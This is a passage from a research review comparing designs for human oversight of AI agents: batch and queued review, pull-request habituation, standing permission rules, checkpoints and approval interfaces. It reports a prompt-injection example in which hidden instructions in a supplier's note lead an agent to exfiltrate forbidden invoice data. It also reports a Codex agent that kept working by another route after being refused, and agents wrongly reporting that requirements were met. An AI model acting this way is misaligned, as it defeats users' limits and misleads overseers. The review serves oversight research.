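The likely reason is that there was no vigilance decrement to correct. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers also examined how the first reader's decisions changed over a batch. The chance of detecting a cancer was about the same for the fortieth woman as for the first, but the share of women sent for tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. Differences between the women explained part of this fall, which shrank after the researchers accounted for age and previous screening. EMJ's *Batch Reading in Breast Cancer Screening Cuts False Positives and Speeds Diagnosis* reports a similar pattern in more than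 120,000 tomosynthesis examinations, with false alarms and reading times falling as a batch went on.

Taylor-Phillips said readers seemed to get "into the zone", according to AuntMinnie's *What's the sweet spot for batch reading mammograms?*. Comparing each image with many recent ones may make it easier to tell what is normal. Or readers may only have become less willing to recall women. If they start out recalling women on very slight suspicion, they can stop recalling the least suspicious cases with little risk of missing a cancer.

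These results apply to fairly short sessions. A batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes, and readers typically finished two batches in a day. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues didn't record breaks, working hours or fatigue. They found no sign that the remedy worked better in later batches, but this doesn't show that someone could review agents' requests all afternoon without missing more.

### Review that waits and review that people can skip

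The term "non-blocking" could describe two kinds of review that don't interrupt the reviewer. A radiologist can choose when to read a batch of mammograms but must eventually read them, while a clinician can leave a passive drug alert in a sidebar unread forever. Likewise, some requests to approve an agent's actions can only be postponed, and others can be ignored entirely.

| Arrangement | Hospital example | Agent example | If the reviewer does nothing |
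|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate and required | Nearly hard-stop alert | Blocking prompt | The order or action doesn't go ahead |
| Delayed but required | Batch of mammograms | Queued approval that waits for an answer | The case or action stays open |
| Optional | Sidebar alert | A log, or a plan that starts on a timer | The order or action goes ahead |

Queued approval resembles batch reading only if the developer eventually decides every request. If the harness runs or refuses an action when nobody answers, the developer can skip the review as easily as a clinician can skip a sidebar alert. Blecker and colleagues' clinicians suggested a reasonable compromise, which here would mean keeping a request in a quiet list at first and interrupting the developer only if it is still there at the end of the day.

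Reading mammograms in batches mainly reduced false alarms, and none of the studies showed that it clearly helped radiologists find more cancers. Developers who review agent actions already refuse so few requests that missing the harmful ones is probably their larger problem, so even a queue that requires verdicts may not give them the help they most need.

The English trial is also encouraging because its readers kept finding cancers at the same rate, even though they found cancer in fewer than 1 in 100 women. This suggests that rarity alone doesn't make reviewers stop looking. In Anthropic's test, however, the catch rate was lower later in a session.

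Training and feedback probably account for much of the difference. England's readers must be accredited, read at least 5,000 cases a year and take an annual test on a set of mammograms. Every month, their centres review cancers that appeared between screenings, so readers can learn what they missed. A developer who gets a hundred prompts a day would reach 5,000 in 50 days, but usually without a test or a way to find out which approvals were mistakes. Seeded tests could provide some of this feedback if reviewers saw which planted requests they had missed.

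Mammograms also suit batch reading better than most agent requests do. A mammogram doesn't change while it waits, and the evidence the reader needs is mostly in the image and the woman's earlier mammograms. What a command such as `npm test` does can change while it waits, and most of the evidence a reviewer needs isn't in the command itself. Mammograms in a batch are also similar to each other, whereas a developer's queue might contain a database change, an email and a new software package from three different projects. Grouping similar requests, and showing each one with the files it affects, would bring the queue closer to the conditions in which batch reading worked.

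## Reviewing agents' pull requests hours later

Software developers already have a review queue in pull requests, which keep proposed code changes outside the main version of a project until somebody merges them. An agent that has fixed a bug can open a pull request and start on something else. Hours later, a reviewer can compare the old and new code side by side, usually with automatic test results, and approve the change, request changes or only comment. Pull requests are probably the most widely used form of asynchronous review for agents' work.

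A pull request holds back only the merge. By the time it opens, the agent has already run the commands it used to write and test the code, so the review is queued approval for the code but after-the-fact review for the commands. For example, a reviewer who rejects the change can keep a back door out of the product but can't recover a password that the agent leaked while testing.

### Review that many projects skip

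Each project decides whether a person must review a pull request before it is merged. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev, a large collection from public GitHub projects. They found no recorded review for 61% of them. AI agents alone reviewed most of the rest, and people took part in reviewing only about 16% of the total.

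In projects that had both kinds of pull request, people took part in reviewing 30% of those from agents and 31% of those from other people, so this doesn't seem to be neglect of agents' code in particular. Their comments differed more. About 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed style check, compared with under 2% on pull requests from people. The records also leave out anyone who read a change and merged it without leaving a review.

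### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* uses AIDev to track 400 people who each reviewed at least 10 agent pull requests, totaling 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The table compares the first and last tenth of their reviews, except for delay, where it compares the first and second halves.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
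| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |
| Median delay from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

The approval rates look low next to the 97% for Claude Code's permission prompts because the total includes reviews that only left comments. These reviews made up 61% of the first tenth and 52% of the last. Among reviews that gave a verdict, the share that approved rose from 71% to 88%. Over the same period, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less approving.

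The 22% fall in comments on specific lines could mean that people were reading less carefully. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 percentage points left about half a comment fewer per review, while those whose rate stayed stable commented about as much as before. But some of this link comes from how the study counts reviews. Comment-only reviews must contain a comment and approvals need not, so someone who shifts from commenting to approving will usually write fewer comments, even if they read just as closely.

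### Better agents, justified trust or less care

The study compares agents' pull requests with 6,618 written by people in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved the agents' changes in 31% of reviews and people's changes in 38%. By June, the rate for people's changes had fallen to 29%, about 10 points below the rate for agents', so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. But this comparison uses monthly averages, because too few reviewers had reviewed enough of both agents' and people's changes in both periods.

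Easier changes don't seem to explain the rise either, since the median size of agents' pull requests barely moved. But size is a crude measure of difficulty, because fifty lines could correct spelling mistakes or rewrite the login system.

To separate experience from calendar time, the study fitted a model to each of 343 reviewers. Approval rose with experience for 65% of them and with date for only 46%. If agents had improved for everyone, the date should have mattered more. But a reviewer's experience grows as the date advances, and the median reviewer in the study had done only 17 reviews, too few to separate the two reliably.

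Better agents therefore remain a possible explanation. People who reviewed several agents became more approving of Codex, Copilot and Devin by similar amounts, which suggests that improvements to a single product don't explain the change. But all three received updates in 2025. Reviewers who also assign the work may have learned which tasks to give an agent, which would improve the pull requests they saw even if the agent stayed the same.

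Reviewers may also have started out too suspicious. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom reported lower initial trust in AI-authored pull requests than in those written by people. If the agents turned out better than reviewers had feared, it would be reasonable for them to approve more of the agents' changes.

*Habituation at the Gate* favours habituation under a growing workload over justified trust, arguing that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as deeply. That argument is weak, because justified trust is also a good reason to read less. The longer delay does suggest a growing workload, but reviews submitted longer after a pull request opened were not clearly more likely to approve it.

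The study shows that reviewers changed their behaviour, but it can't show whether they caught a smaller share of bad pull requests, because it has no measure of defects. Suppose that 20 of the first 100 pull requests are bad, and that reviewers request changes on 56% of the bad ones and none of the good ones, which gives the observed rate of 11.2%. The later rate of 5.6% could mean that agents now submit only 10 bad pull requests per 100 and reviewers still catch 56% of them. It could equally mean that agents still submit 20 and reviewers now catch only 28%. The data also end in July 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are now.

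### How a backlog becomes a deadline

Pull requests usually have no countdown, but a backlog can rush a reviewer much as a countdown would. The average number of pull requests waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average delay. A reviewer who gets 12 a day therefore has about two waiting at any time if the average delay is 3.9 hours, and about seven if it is 13.5 hours. With seven waiting, each extra minute spent on the first delays the other six. Even if the agents have other work, colleagues may need the code, and waiting changes can conflict with newer ones.

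Developers describe this pressure in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Some approve changes without reviewing them thoroughly because they have too many to read or want to unblock a colleague. One said of the people waiting, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also reported more pressure from volume, and 26% called low-effort AI pull requests from newcomers a major problem.

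*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests up to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

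People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but roughly doubled their approvals without comment.

This looks more like reviewers spreading a fixed amount of attention over more work than like habituation, which would probably have reduced the number of commented reviews as well. Approving without comment isn't necessarily careless, since the AI reviewer may already have pointed out the obvious problems and left the person with nothing to add.

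Besides backlog, the size of a pull request may delay its review. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that Claude Code's pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, compared with one to four hours for other agents'. Claude Code's were also much larger, with a median of 495 changed lines, and reviewers may have put them off until they had time.

### Review and later repairs

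Records of later fixes can partly make up for the missing data on defects, since a bug that reviewers miss may need fixing after the merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) found that 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests.

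Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026. Within 180 days of a merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Agents' code also triggered about 1.5 times as many high-severity security warnings per line as people's did.

Products differ, however, in how often their merged changes are reverted, or undone. Kraishan looked for signs of a revert within 90 days and found them for 6.1% of Codex's merged changes, 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of Devin's. Codex had the lowest rate even though its pull requests were the least likely to have a recorded review. These rates are approximate because the method counts any commit that looks like a revert and touches the pull request's most-changed file, even if it undid something else.

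Comparing agents with people doesn't show whether review prevents defects, so the next table lists evidence linking the amount of review to what happened later.

| Study | Difference in review | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, all projects pooled | Slightly less review activity and time | More likely to need a fix |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, within a project | Ten times as much review activity | 2.4 times the odds of a fix |
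| Xia and Miller | 10 percentage points more pull requests merged without review | About 6% more later changes to agents' lines, relative to people's |
| He and colleagues | Share with a human reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21% | Reverts became a slightly smaller share of pull requests |

The first two rows come from the same pull requests but show opposite results. Within a project, difficult changes probably attract more discussion and also need more fixes, which makes review look harmful. In comparisons across projects, skipping review may look worse than it is because projects that skip it may have weaker tests or less experienced developers.

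Xia and Miller's result is the most direct evidence that skipping review matters, but it covers all later changes to the code, including new features. It was barely statistically significant, and the six project characteristics they examined together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) reports that AI-introduced defects last longer and spread further where review is shallow. Review may catch these defects, or careful projects may also do other things well.

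The steady revert rate at He and colleagues' company is reassuring, but it doesn't show what share of defects reviewers catch. It leaves out defects that nobody has noticed, and a team that reads less code may notice fewer. A successful merge is also weak evidence of quality. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and found that they often introduced new problems, mostly poor coding practices but also some severe bugs.

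### How developers check an agent's work

Interviews give a better idea of what people do when they open the code. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in mid-2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. Most were very experienced programmers. They set limits before an agent started, planned the work with it and reviewed the result, but rarely watched it in real time. The researchers suspect this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

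The developers used four shortcuts when reviewing finished work. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They also skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well.

These shortcuts save time, but they can all fail at once, because an agent that misunderstands the task may repeat the same mistake in its plan, code and tests. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after checking that every line "looked legit". The developer read everything but may not have known enough Go to recognise a mistake, a problem that a longer deadline wouldn't have solved.

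When developers asked for a correction, they felt they had to review the whole change again, because the agent may alter other parts of the code while fixing the problem. Refusing a change can therefore take more work than approving it, even when no agent is waiting. Some developers still read every line of important code but give agents much more freedom with prototypes.

### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

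Reviewers who can choose their own time may still find the work dull. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports on three months with eight university tutors who reviewed logs of students' conversations with an AI learning assistant, after the students had received the answers. The tutors had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week but could skip most of the 2,493 interactions over the course.

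The tutors found the workload manageable but the task repetitive, and they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. In the ninth week, the researchers introduced five new features and updated the assistant using the tutors' feedback.

| Change | What the tutors made of it |
|---|---|
| Filter conversations, for example by length | They could choose more interesting ones |
| Share conversations with other tutors | It created a sense of community |
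| Receive comments on their own feedback | They valued these but wanted them more often |
| Save conversations for later | One tutor used this to discuss cases with colleagues |
| Send messages to students | They could address mistakes directly, but students couldn't reply |
| One update to the assistant | It showed that feedback could have an effect, but they wanted this to happen continuously |

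The study measured the tutors' experience through workshops, meetings and questionnaires. After the changes, seven of the eight rated their sense of mastery higher. But all but one rated the task the same or worse for connecting with other people, even though they had praised the sharing feature. The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and the study had no comparison group.

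Nobody measured whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes. That would have required an agreed definition of a mistake, which the tutors didn't have. One tutor realised they had criticised something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Somebody has to decide how the assistant should behave, because better buttons can't resolve that inconsistency.

The filter could even lower the catch rate if tutors use it to skip dull conversations that contain serious mistakes. Showing reviewers the riskiest agent actions along with a random sample of the rest would be safer.

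### Keeping the queue short enough to read

When an agent doesn't have to stop for approval, it can keep working, and reviewers can read its changes when they're able to concentrate and spend more time on the important ones. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that agents' security-related pull requests received more than twice as many comments as others and took longer to review. Developers merged 61.5% of them, compared with 77.3% of the others. This suggests that reviewers still look more closely when more is at stake, though agents may also write worse security code.

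The queue doesn't give reviewers the knowledge or feedback they lack, though. *Habituation at the Gate* proposes showing reviewers their approval rates over time, together with data on later defects. It also suggests rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals.

The queue also doesn't limit how much agents produce. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes can skip human review. Xia and Miller argue that agents must work at a pace people can control. A cap on each agent's unreviewed pull requests, like Errico's cap on held actions, would keep agents to such a pace, but an agent would again have to stop and wait once the reviewer had fallen several changes behind.

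## Replacing single approvals with rules, checkpoints and full records

Another way to shorten the queue is to stop asking people to approve actions one at a time. A person can decide about a whole class of actions in advance, check the agent's work at a few chosen points, or read a full record of what it did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists other options, such as reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions. Researchers tested several of these designs in 2026, but not every study measured whether people stopped more bad actions.

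### Rules that mostly said "ask"

A standing rule lets a person think about a type of action once, while no agent is waiting. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. In August 2026, they supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day of email, errands and travel. Eleven actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the user's request. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions.

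One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had reviewed the actions, allowing eight and leaving ten for the participant to decide. The third group first chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four classes of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these classes and ran automatically for this group.

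| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After Yan adjusted for the actions and their order, the group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

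In the second comparison, the model sent all seven overreaching actions to the participants, so people made every decision about overreach in that group too. The second comparison therefore doesn't compare people with a model either.

The standing rules did badly partly because they left most decisions to prompts. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreaching actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and the other 199 triggered prompts. Participants approved 133 of those, so 148 overreaching actions ran.

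This explains how the actions got through, but not why people with standing rules approved more of them than people without. Some of the gap arises because participants who strongly objected to an assistant reading their messages could choose "never", which left more lenient people to answer the prompts about it. But that can't explain all of it, because even counting the actions that "never" rules blocked, 60% of all overreach ran in the group with standing rules, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Having fewer prompts doesn't explain it either, since automated review produced about as few. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's experiment can't test this.

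Approving overreach wasn't always a mistake. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, even if the user might welcome it. Among people asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, and some people may have wanted the $12 travel insurance. Other results are harder to explain as welcome help. Of the people asked to approve every action, 21% let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, compared with 48% of people with standing rules. For reading private messages, the rates were 35% and 74%.

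A stricter definition of harm might not have settled the matter. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions agreed only moderately about which were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

"Ask" was often a sensible choice for such broad rules. A ban on deletion would have stopped the assistant from deleting an old work timesheet it had no reason to touch, but also from removing a duplicate itinerary. Both actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule there would have blocked only overreach. But participants couldn't know that when they wrote the rules, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". Yan suggests narrower rules, such as rules for a particular recipient or amount, and a preview of the prompts each rule would produce.

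The rules cut prompts by about 39% but saved only around 13 seconds, and the true effect could have been a loss of 21 seconds. The time spent writing rules would matter less over months of use. Yan also added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, but in the original sample alone, people with standing rules still blocked 25 points less overreach than those asked to approve each action.

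A firm rule works only if the software recognises the actions it covers. Yan built a classifier that sorts an agent's tools by their names, descriptions and input formats. In simulations with "never" rules, it missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Yan had checked the categories used in the experiment in advance, so rules in real use could miss more.

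### Why people want to be asked

Yan didn't ask participants for their reasons. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Yan excluded people like these, so their explanations may not apply to that experiment's participants, but they do suggest why a rule for a whole class is hard to write.

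Practitioners judged the same permission differently depending on the task, the folder and whether the agent was in a sandbox. Two-thirds were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task, and it is hard to judge whether a request fits before the task exists. Around 22% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time.

However, people who want to be asked don't always read the request. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee described deciding "I'm not going to read anything" when they had three hours to deliver something. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. An "ask" rule therefore postpones the decision to a moment when the person may have much less time to think.

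About 62% of practitioners said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never grant full administrator rights. In Yan's experiment, participants answered questions about example cases before the simulated day began. Those with standing rules were later asked about 56 overreaching actions that matched examples they had answered "never" to, but they approved 24 of them. They may have had good reasons once they saw the details, but a binding rule would have held them to their first answer.

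Software could learn rules from people's past approvals instead of asking people to write them. Salerno and colleagues warn against this because people may approve requests repeatedly when they are tired or facing a deadline. Yan proposes that the system suggest a narrow rule after several similar approvals and let the user confirm it. This is safer, but someone who approved the earlier requests without reading them may well approve the suggested rule the same way.

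The interviews also show that an agent can obey a permission and still ignore what the user meant. One person gave an agent access to an entire workspace so it could change one project, and it also changed others. Another refused several requests while debugging with Codex. The agent stopped asking but carried on by another route, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people refuse a whole approach instead of only one action. For example, a user could forbid anything that requires their password, since blocking one password file leaves other routes to the password open.

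More than half of the survey's respondents wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. But 42% sometimes skipped or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because they were tired, short of time or faced with too much text, and they might skip a longer record too.

### Where to put a checkpoint

A checkpoint stops the agent partway through a task so that a person can check several steps together. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out where to place checkpoints to finish the task correctly in the least time.

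In an initial observation, eight people each supervised agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip or filling a shopping cart. They usually began by checking whether the result was right. If it wasn't, they went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything from that point.

Zhou and colleagues' model adds up the time this takes. Suppose the person has verified everything up to step i and the next checkpoint comes after step j. The expected time to finish is

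T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D + F + R + V(m − 1)]

where the sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. C is the time to confirm the result at step j, D the time to search from step i + 1 to the error, F the time to explain the fix, and R the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j. V(k) is the shortest expected time to finish after verifying step k. The chance of no error is the product of the steps' success rates, so it falls as checkpoints move further apart. An algorithm starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best next checkpoint from each step.

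An example shows why the location of the error matters. Suppose a task has 12 steps and takes the times Zhou and colleagues used in a simulation of image editing: 10 seconds to confirm a result, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo one. If the only check comes at the end and the error is at step 3, the person spends 10 seconds on the check and 9 finding the error, waits 100 for the agent to redo ten steps, and spends 10 on a second check, for a total of 129 seconds. The table leaves out the agent's first attempt and the explanation of the fix, which take the same time under both schedules.

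| Where the error is | Check after step 12 only | Check after steps 4, 8 and 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | 129 seconds | 69 seconds |
| Step 11 | 73 seconds | 69 seconds |
| No error | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |

The best checkpoint schedule depends on how reliable the agent is. In simulations of a 16-step task, the best schedule had a check at nearly every step when each step had a 70% chance of success or less, and one check at the end when each had a 99% chance. Checkpoints also clustered around unreliable steps in the middle of a task.

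Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every type of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end. Checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. They saved about 29% of the time when errors came early and about 2% when errors came in the middle, but made the task 4.5% slower when errors came late.

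Both runs in each pair contained an error in the same place, so the comparison left out error-free runs, where checkpoints only add time. At the assumed success rates, only about a third of runs would have finished without a mistake, and checkpoints would save less time with a more reliable agent. Participants had no other work to do, and the model doesn't account for the disruption checkpoints would cause if they did.

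More importantly for approval, Zhou and colleagues measured time and preference but not how many errors people missed. Their model assumes the person always recognises a wrong result at a checkpoint, yet people failed to identify an error in 5 of the 40 trials in the researchers' first study. A missed error could cause more trouble with checkpoints than without them, because the person would treat the earlier steps as verified and start any later search in the wrong place.

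Errors can also do more than waste time. If each of 16 steps has a 99% chance of success, about 15% of runs will contain an error, and under the model, no one would check for these errors until the end. Waiting is fine for a shopping cart but not for an email that has already gone to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

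They also suggest reviewing the agent's plan first, since many early errors come from a misunderstood goal. Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that people do use this kind of check to change what the agent is about to do.

### Faster checking and false confidence

A checkpoint helps only if people can find the mistake in what the agent shows them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined this in three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and records its steps and screenshots.

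In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only half of those participants noticed. Others saw signs of a problem but didn't act on them. One noticed that the agent had left the official website, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

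The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist showed whether the result met each requirement and what the agent had assumed. Participants identified wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The checklist took almost nine minutes per task on average, compared with about six and a half for the others. Each format was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

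Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. An agent can visit the right websites in a sensible order and still copy the wrong number. A flowchart would show the order of the steps but not the copying error.

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record. Readers could click on a requirement or an assumption to see the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, half with this interface and half with the ordinary record. They had a soft limit of five minutes per task, after which a timer turned red. The counts in the middle two rows below are calculated from the averages in the paper.

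| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The catch rate was the same with both interfaces, at 54%. With the new interface, people who found an error did so about 40 seconds sooner, while those who missed one were more confident that the answer was right. Both differences are uncertain because there were so few cases. There may have been no gain in speed, and the data only just rule out no change in confidence.

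The green ticks on the checklist may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a tick. Participants could search the web and redo the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces.

A useful checklist would therefore need to draw on what the agent actually did. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether a software monitor can find important choices that the agent didn't report, such as an assumption about an unclear request, and point the user to the evidence.

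### Eighty reviewers and a forbidden spreadsheet

Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study reviewed finished work, too late to prevent a mistake. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) showed people the agent's history before they approved its next action.

They were interested in the problem Errico raised, in which steps that are each permitted do harm together. In one example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the approval prompt shows that the agent is about to send data the user had forbidden.

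Eighty volunteers, split evenly among four interfaces, each made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests. The first interface showed a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log, but placed the instructions beside the action, linked the relevant events and described their combined effect in one statement. In the example, the interface showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would now send it to the auditor. The reviewer still had to judge whether that broke the instructions.

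| | Short prompt | Exact details | Full log | Organised account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds | 38.6 seconds | 33.2 seconds |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Showing reviewers the full log instead of the short prompt raised the catch rate from 45% to 67.5%, while false refusals rose by only about four points. This means reviewers were better at telling requests they should refuse from ones they should approve, not just refusing more often. They also took more than twice as long and found the work more demanding.

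Organising the evidence may have helped further, but this is less certain. After adjustment, reviewers with the organised account approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often than those with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. They approved 103 of 120 legitimate requests, compared with 105 for those with the log. This small difference could be due to chance, though the data don't rule out a loss of about 11 percentage points. The organised account seemed to save roughly five seconds per decision.

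The organised account made no difference when the danger depended on several linked steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one statement is too short to explain a chain of files, and propose a diagram or a step-by-step account instead.

Every statement in the experiment was correct, which real software couldn't guarantee. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 107 of 120 violations. It reported too little evidence to judge six and missed the other seven. Nobody has tested whether reviewers would catch a violation if the account left it out. The misplaced confidence in the Microsoft study suggests they might not.

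If only 10 of 1,000 requests in ordinary work were harmful, and reviewers still read as carefully as they did here, they would catch 4.5 harmful requests with the short prompt and refuse about 83 acceptable ones. With the full log, they would catch 6.8 and refuse about 124. At the median times, the log would add around six hours of reading, or nearly three hours for each extra harmful request caught. That could be worthwhile for access to a company's customer records but not for edits to a draft.

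### Timing, evidence and the size of the decision

None of these experiments tested whether people review better when the agent keeps working. But they show that other changes could easily produce the same result, because designs that don't make people review on the agent's schedule usually differ from a blocking prompt in other ways too.

| Design | When the person decides | What they usually see | What one answer covers |
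|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking prompt | While the agent waits | One command | One action |
| Standing rule | Before the agent starts | The name of a class of actions | Every later action in that class |
| Checkpoint | At chosen points in the task | Several steps and the result so far | Everything since the last check |
| Pull request | Often hours later | Changed code and test results | A whole piece of work |
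| Finished record | After the actions have run | The full history | A whole task |

Suppose a company replaces its short blocking prompts with a queue that shows the full log, and its catch rate rises from 45% to 70%. Most of that 25-point gain may come from the log rather than the queue. Hossain and colleagues raised the catch rate by 22.5 points by showing the full log, without changing whether the agent waited. If a blocking prompt with the same log would also catch 67.5% at this company, the queue itself added only 2.5 points.

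The queue could still be useful. Reviewers took about 22 seconds longer to read the log than the short prompt, and they might be more willing to spend that time when no agent is idle. An experiment to test this would need four groups, with either a short prompt or a full log in either a blocking or a queued design. If the log helped more in the queued design than in the blocking design, the two changes would be reinforcing each other.

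Decision size can also distort comparisons between reviewing whole records and reviewing single actions. If each action has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 11% of 12-step records contain at least one error. Record reviewers therefore see a bad record about 11 times as often as action reviewers see a bad action, which gives them more reason to look carefully. The two catch rates measure different things, because rejecting a record counts as one success even if it contains three errors. Rejecting a whole task also discards more work than rejecting one command.

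Yan acknowledges that the three groups differed in both when people decided and how much each decision covered. The experiment therefore compares complete designs and can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Zhou and colleagues' checkpoints likewise changed both when people checked and how many steps they had to check at once. The average time per confirmation fell by 38%, probably because people had fewer steps to consider.

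These features don't have to change together. Wang and colleagues classify the size of a decision separately from the information shown. A fair test of queued approval would show two groups of reviewers the same actions, one at a time and on the same screen, but let the agent continue while approval is pending in only one group. It would also need to include planted harmful requests, rare enough to resemble ordinary work, and give reviewers something else to do while they waited.
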